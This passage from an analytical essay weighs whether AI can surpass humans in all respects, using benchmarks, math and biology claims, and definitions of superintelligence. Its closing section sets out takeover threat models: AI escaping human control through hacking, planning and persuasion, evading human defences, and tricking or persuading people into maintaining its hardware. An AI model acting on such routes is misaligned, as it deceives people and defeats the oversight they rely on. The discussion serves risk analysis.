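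The model's success rate is also hard to work out. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If each of the 372 groups settled one problem, the rate would be about 9 per cent, but the groups and problems may not correspond one to one. OpenAI has not published the problems the model failed to solve, though Sutherland thinks it should. Several mathematicians suspect that the model came up with some of the questions itself. If so, its successes may be weaker evidence that it can solve problems people choose.

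The release also showed that a model can now produce proofs much faster than people can read them. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved but could not understand the paper. Computer checking helps establish whether a proof is correct. Mint reports that the solution OpenAI proposed in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took 88 hours to find and 17 to formalise and verify. But if a proof is meant to help people understand something, human reading speed remains a limit.

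The Navier–Stokes result also led to a dispute about how much of it came from the model. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

### The enzyme dispute and the comparison between fields

A similar dispute arose in biology in the same month. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new system of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. A New York Times article, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, then reported that a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

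If the Copenhagen group is right, Claude began with the results of years of other people's research. It may still have contributed something by noticing what the group had missed in those findings, as a sped-up Einstein might have in the physics of 1862. But this would be an example of getting more from existing data rather than replacing experiments with reasoning. To measure Claude's contribution, one would need to know exactly what the group told it and how close the group already was to the discovery.

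The contrast between hundreds of mathematical results and one disputed enzyme is consistent with the idea that waiting for experiments slows research. But the mathematical results are a company's selected output and the enzyme is a single case, so neither measures how fast its field as a whole is advancing. Mathematics also has the advantage that computers can check many answers automatically, which lets developers train a model on vast numbers of problems and reward it for each correct answer. Biology has few problems like that. Pinker made a related point in his second exchange with Aaronson, where he wrote that nobody will cure cancer by training a network on "half a trillion diseases and their cures", a dataset that does not exist.

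Mathematical answers are usually easy to check and require no new observations, so AI's rapid progress in mathematics cannot show which of these matters more. Software engineering could help to separate them. Testing whether a change makes a program faster requires an experiment, but running and timing the program may take only seconds. If AI improved as quickly at such work as it has at mathematics, how long experiments take would matter more than whether a field needs them. Biologists could then gain a great deal from getting results sooner, for example through automated laboratories, even if reasoning could never replace their experiments.

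## What surpassing humans in all respects would require

A system that surpassed every mathematician at mathematics might still write worse novels than Jane Austen and worse jokes than most people. Claims about superintelligence usually cover more than one field, but definitions differ on how many.

### What the definitions demand

A definition has to specify which activities count, which people the machine must beat and what tools each side may use. Good's definition requires superiority in every intellectual activity, and Bostrom's in "virtually all" domains of interest. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, illustrates Bostrom's definition with a chart of 20 domains, where the superintelligence leads humans in 17. He uses "savant" for a system that is far ahead in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold.

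Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, sets the hardest standard. He defines an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn anything that any other agent could learn, and concludes that it would be the same as a superintelligence. Humans don't meet this definition, and if we take it literally, neither does any computer program, because Putnam's argument shows that for any program that learns to predict sequences, another program can learn a sequence that the first cannot.

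| Definition | Activities | Whom the system must beat |
|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | All intellectual activities | The best person at each |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans, at a level he leaves open |
| Goldfeder and colleagues' adaptable intelligence | Any task humans can do, after a chance to learn it, and other useful tasks | Humans |
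| Yampolskiy's AGI | Anything that an agent could learn | No one, but it must match every other agent |

Whether a system surpasses humans can depend on which people it is compared with. For *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), the company Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified accounting tasks. Their accuracy averaged about 37 per cent and ranged from 0 to about 90 per cent. A system that scored 60 per cent would have surpassed the average accountant but not the best. The choice of accountants made no difference for Claude Opus 5, which scored 100 per cent on all 20 of its attempts.

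Humanity as a whole is harder to surpass than any one person. Yampolskiy argued that an agent combining the abilities of the machines of 2020 would outperform any individual on average across all possible problems, but perhaps not humanity acting together. Even an agent that outperformed every individual on average could still be worse than people at many activities.

The comparison also depends on which tools people may use. A person with a calculator beats any unaided person at arithmetic. If people may use the AI itself, it can hardly surpass them except in speed, because they can pass on its answers. The comparison makes more sense if people have only the tools that existed before the AI did.

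### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom described three forms superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many minds that together far outperform any existing group or individual. A quality superintelligence thinks much better than people do, not only faster.

Aaronson's fast Einstein is an example of the first form. It would not meet Good's definition, because a sped-up Einstein could write more novels than Austen but not necessarily better ones.

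A collective's performance depends on how well its members work together. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an Anthropic engineer gave Claude Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it to design a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop. This is Anthropic's own account of one experiment.

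Skillprint's *Which AI Collaborates Best with Humans?* (2026) reports the opposite result from a video game in which a virtual rope ties the players together. Teams of people won 84 per cent of their games, while teams of different AI models won 14 per cent and did worse as they grew from two members to four. Skillprint sells evaluations of how people and AI work together. Its human teams played only 25 games, but the gap is too large to be chance. Players tied together have to adjust to one another constantly, whereas programmers can divide an operating system into parts and work on them separately.

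For the quality form, Yampolskiy cites programs that can identify smokers from photographs of their retinas. He also quotes a thought experiment by LeCun about the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, with neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. LeCun argues that if a surgeon reconnected the fibres in random order, even in infancy, the brain would never learn to see as well as it normally does. A simple neural network in which every input connects to every unit in the next layer would learn equally well from the scrambled picture, because the order of its inputs doesn't affect its learning.

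Quality and speed are hard to separate, because a person could do a neural network's calculations by hand, given enough time. Yampolskiy suggests counting a task as impossible for humans to learn if it would take an average person more than 120 years, a generous lifespan. By that test, some of a machine's advantages would count as differences in quality only because it is so much faster.

### Felten's centre fielder

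In Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ed Felten answered Kevin Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He used the example of a baseball centre fielder, who has to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit both accurately and hard. Felten wrote that every major-league centre fielder is vastly better than he is at all of these skills, so they are better centre fielders than he is, however much each skill counts.

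A commenter objected that we know which skills a centre fielder needs and can measure them, but we don't understand intelligence as well. This is a problem for anyone who claims that a machine is better than people in all respects, since there may be respects that nobody has thought to test. It is less of a problem for Felten's own point, which is only that "smarter" can have a meaning without a single scale.

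The example works because the gap between a professional and an amateur is so large. Two professionals often could not be ranked this way. The example also covers only baseball, and Felten is presumably better than most centre fielders at computer science.

Felten pointed out that a superintelligence could exist even if all of Kelly's objections were correct, because it would only have to outperform humans. He expected machines to surpass humans gradually, in one dimension after another. Until they led in every dimension, machines and humans would each be better at some things, perhaps for a long time.

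### The chance of leading on every ability

Suppose a forecaster thinks that a future system has a 95 per cent chance of being better than people at each of 20 abilities, and that these chances are independent. The chance that it leads on all 20 is

0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36

With 100 abilities, the chance would be about 0.6 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of leading on all 20, the system would need about a 99.7 per cent chance on each.

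Bostrom's definition is far easier to satisfy because it requires only "virtually all". If that means at least 17 of the 20, as in Sotos's chart, the same system has a 98 per cent chance of qualifying, whereas it would probably fall short if it had to surpass humans in all 20.

The chances are unlikely to be independent. A system that plans better than expected may also negotiate better than expected. In a simple model, the system's lead on each ability follows a bell curve, and every pair of leads has the same correlation.

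| Correlation between leads | Chance of leading on all 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36% |
| 0.5 | about 66% |
| 0.8 | about 81% |
| 1 | 95% |

In every row, the system leads on an average of 19 abilities. Correlation only makes its failures more likely to occur together, so it falls behind less often, but on more abilities at once when it does.

Combining specialised systems can also improve the odds. If three systems each have an independent 80 per cent chance of surpassing humans on any given ability, any one of them has only about a 1 per cent chance of surpassing humans on all 20. A bundle that always uses the best of the three falls short on an ability only if all three do, and the chance of that is 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 0.8 per cent. The bundle's chance of surpassing humans on all 20 is therefore 0.992<sup>20</sup>, or about 85 per cent.

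Developers could build such a bundle from existing models. In the scores Hindustan Times lists, Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at programming (69.9 to 61.2 per cent) but lower at office tasks (51.4 to 53.9 per cent). But a person or program would have to choose the right model for each task, and the bundle wouldn't fix a weakness that all its models share.

### Incoherent, unrealisable or unbuilt

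Pinker has called superintelligence incoherent. In his second exchange with Aaronson, he explained that one could define it, as one could a miracle, a perpetual motion machine or a square circle, and might even recognise it, but that this did not make it coherent "in the sense of being physically realizable".

Aaronson replied that a perpetual motion machine, unlike a square circle, is a coherent idea because we would recognise one if we saw it, even though physics presumably rules it out. He thought we would recognise a superintelligence too. It might be a being whose understanding was as far beyond that of the mathematician John von Neumann as von Neumann's was beyond an average person's.

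Pinker rejected this test, saying that he could also claim to recognise a square circle, by its four equal perpendicular sides and the equal distance of all its points from the centre. By "incoherent" he meant that superintelligence, like Superman's powers, corresponds to no single phenomenon in the world. But since separate machines can match those powers one by one, machines could also surpass people at every mental task without having any single thing called superintelligence. Pinker objects to an explanation of how machines would do this, but Felten's definition doesn't depend on one.

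Physics does not seem to rule out a superintelligence in Felten's sense. Every human ability exists in some physical brain. If a computer can simulate a brain, one machine could in principle contain simulations of the best mathematician, the best novelist and so on, and run them all faster than the originals. Aaronson similarly said he did not see how a physicalist, someone who thinks that minds are entirely physical, could call such a scenario impossible to realise.

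The remaining question is whether anyone will build it. Pinker recalled that people in the 1960s predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which we still don't have because they would be very hard to make and of doubtful benefit. Driving looks simple, but in 2022 it still seemed to him years if not decades from being solved, and he argued that we should multiply that difficulty by all the tasks in "everything". He also asked what incentive anyone would have to duplicate an entire human.

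Aaronson thought much of this was a question of timescale. The nineteenth-century sceptic in his computer example could have been right about how hard a computer would be to build but wrong to conclude that the idea made no sense. Aaronson believed that the best self-driving cars were already nearly as safe as human drivers. By 2025, Waymo was running driverless taxis in several American cities, which supports his view of the timing. Waymo's engineers worked specifically on driving, so its success also supports Pinker's view of the method.

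Pinker's point about incentives looks weaker than it did, because companies that sell general-purpose models have a reason to keep adding abilities, though no obvious reason to copy every human one.

### The gap between humans and chimpanzees

MIRI accepts much of the criticism. It answers "No" in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. MIRI adds that more computing hardware may not always produce a smarter AI, and that greater intelligence may not always bring more power.

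It then argues that a machine could still be far ahead of humans, even if intelligence is not a single quantity and the machine has limits. Animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet humans are far ahead of chimpanzees. Human intelligence has many limits, and people still reached the moon.

The comparison shows that a mind can have an overwhelming advantage without being better at everything. In the experiments by Herrmann and colleagues, young children outperformed chimpanzees only on social tasks, such as learning from others. That advantage may explain much of what humans have achieved, because people who learn from one another can build on the work of earlier generations and do things nobody could do alone, such as reach the moon.

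But humans already have this advantage, so it cannot separate machines from us as it separated us from chimpanzees. Machines would need a different one, such as greater speed or the ability to copy everything one system has learned into a million others. MIRI's example makes a gap above us easier to imagine but does not show that there will be one. It is a better answer to the assumption that progress must stop near the human level, since progress did not stop near the chimpanzee level.

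### The uneven profile of late 2026

AI systems have recently caught up with people on several tests where people used to outperform them easily. The most striking case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games in which players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many levels a player completes and how the number of actions used on each level compares with the median for people who completed it.

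When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6, as R&D World reports. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9 per cent when ARC Prize, which runs the test, used a different harness. The standard harness lets a model keep only what it writes in its notes. The other one, which uses features OpenAI designed, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations.

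Comparisons between models should use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including one of its own, compared the 99.9 per cent from OpenAI's preferred harness with an earlier model's 7.8 per cent on the standard harness. The like-for-like figure, 62.7 per cent, is still eight times the earlier model's score. On 18 November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a newer model had reached 100 per cent. That would be a gain of 0.1 percentage points if it used OpenAI's preferred harness, or 37.3 points if it used the standard one.

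#### What "humans solve every game" means

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but this is true of people as a group. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* includes a game that only 2 of 12 people finished. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7 per cent comes from a different set of games, so we can't compare the two scores exactly. But in September the model may well have been ahead of the average person and still behind the best people on each game.

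ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI. But on the second harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize does not claim the model is an AGI, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

People have also lost their lead on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday puzzles. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7 per cent. The test's makers once wrote on its website that this group outperformed every model, including one that scored 81.9 per cent, but they have since crossed out that claim.

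#### Where people still lead

Household work is still very difficult for AI. In late November, the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine models control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, could play a toy piano but could not get any laundry into a washing machine. Neither could the other eight, so a bundle of all nine would have failed too. In 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, the models put a total of five dishes in the rack.

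Some of this weakness may lie outside the models. A person controlling the same three-fingered robot hands by writing code might also drop the dishes. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control software raised GPT-6 Astra's success at standing bottles upright from 5 out of 10 attempts to all 10, with no change to the model. Bostrom's definition concerns cognitive performance, so its supporters could also argue that laundry doesn't count. But deciding how to grasp a wet shirt is partly a mental task, even though people do it without conscious thought.

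AI systems are also unreliable at some easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions in groups of four similar ones, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on single attempts, but consistently right across a whole group only about 86 per cent of the time. Most of the wrong answers involved pictures.

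We would expect about this gap from occasional slips. A model with a 97 per cent chance of getting each question right has a 0.97<sup>4</sup>, or about 89 per cent, chance of getting four in a row right. People make slips too, so the result does not by itself show that the models lack an ability that people have, though it is a problem for anyone who needs a perfectly reliable system.

Agents have more trouble with longer everyday tasks. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes a test in which agents handled emails, calendars and receipts. GPT-6 Astra did best, but it succeeded in all three attempts on fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, the agents overlooked the need to pick up a child from school 79.5 per cent of the time, a mistake a parent would rarely make.

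These tests can't show what share of human abilities machines have surpassed, because researchers often design a test around something people still do better and drop it once machines catch up. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the business professor Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an AGI, or a "jagged AGI". Under Good's definition, that unevenness would keep it from being an ultraintelligent machine, however high its best scores were.

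### Headroom in forecasting and persuasion

A machine can surpass people by a wide margin only where there is room for improvement. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named two tasks where they expected little room for improvement. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

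A common measure of forecasts, the Brier score, shows why the headroom might be small. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose that all the available evidence gives an event a 70 per cent chance. The expected scores are:

- for a forecast of 70 per cent: 0.7 × 0.3<sup>2</sup> + 0.3 × 0.7<sup>2</sup> = 0.21
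- for a forecast of 60 per cent: 0.7 × 0.4<sup>2</sup> + 0.3 × 0.6<sup>2</sup> = 0.22

The first forecaster used the evidence perfectly, yet scores less than 5 per cent better than one who was off by 10 percentage points. Over 50 independent questions like this one, the worse forecaster would still score better about 22 per cent of the time.

An AI system has since won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament, for the first time. This shows that machines can compete with the best human entrants, but luck affects who wins any one tournament, and a first-place finish can reflect a small advantage or a large one. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was also about geopolitical events and teams of trained people. The win counts somewhat against their prediction, but repeated wins over such teams by a clear margin would count much more.

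The evidence on persuasion is more damaging to the idea that human professionals are close to the limit of what is possible. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. No system could have beaten professionals by so much if they had been close to that limit.

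Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving to charity is not necessarily against a person's interests, since many donors are glad they gave. Persuading someone to hand over their savings or betray a friend may be much harder. Their exact prediction could still be right, but the study makes it risky to assume that human experts are close to the best possible performance on any task where nobody has measured that limit.

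### Which arguments about risk need superiority in everything

Some arguments about the dangers of AI depend on machines surpassing people at nearly everything, but many do not. Yampolskiy writes that to be dangerous, an AI only has to be superior to humans "in a few strategic domains".

| Argument | What the AI has to be better at |
|---|---|
| People could use AI to cause a catastrophe | One or a few dangerous skills |
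| AI could improve itself faster and faster | AI research |
| AI could escape human control | Skills such as hacking, planning and persuasion |
| AI could defeat every human defence | Every skill that the defenders could use against it |
| AI could survive without people | Nothing, but it must be good enough at everything that keeps its hardware running |
| People would have no work that they do better | All work |

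Sotos argues for worrying about savants first. In his view, an intelligence can do harm only through what it controls, such as weapons, laboratories or the words it can send to people. Joseph Stalin was not superintelligent, but he controlled a state security apparatus that killed a million people in two years. A malicious person with savant software could be similarly dangerous before anyone builds a superintelligence.

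Sotos supports this with a formula. If *N* people are able to end civilisation and each has a probability *P* of doing so in any year, the time by which there is a 50 per cent chance that someone has done it is

ln 0.5 ÷ (*N* × ln(1 − *P*)) years

If 3,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding in any given year, it takes 231 years to reach a 50% chance that at least one of them has succeeded. Adding a superintelligence with the same chance as one of these people shortens that time by only 28 days.

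The result depends heavily on that last assumption. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5 per cent chance each year, equivalent to about 50,000 more people. His formula then gives about 13 years instead of 231. He replies that a world with 50,000 such people is nearer and more likely than a murderous superintelligence. That is a claim about how quickly dangerous skills will spread, which the formula can't test.

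He also argues that savant software for biotechnology must come before superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to excel at biotechnology too. This doesn't follow, since one general system could become good at biotechnology and many other things at the same time. But making laboratories, weapons and networks harder to misuse, as he advises, would help even if savant software doesn't come first.

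The argument that no human defence could work requires a machine with far more than a few advantages over people. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence might foresee and evade everything people tried against it. Sotos answers that it might not be all-seeing, and that its plans might require physical things that take time to make. A machine can also be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that people can exploit. In 2023 a leading Go program, supposedly superhuman at the game, lost 14 of 15 games to the amateur Kellin Pelrine, who exploited a flaw in its play that another program had discovered.

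To do without people, a system would need a much wider range of skills, from mining metals to repairing power stations. The robot's trouble with laundry matters more here than the accountants' low scores. But a system that could not do the repairs itself might still get people to do them by paying, tricking or persuading them, and the donation study suggests that persuasion is one of the skills at which machines already surpass people.
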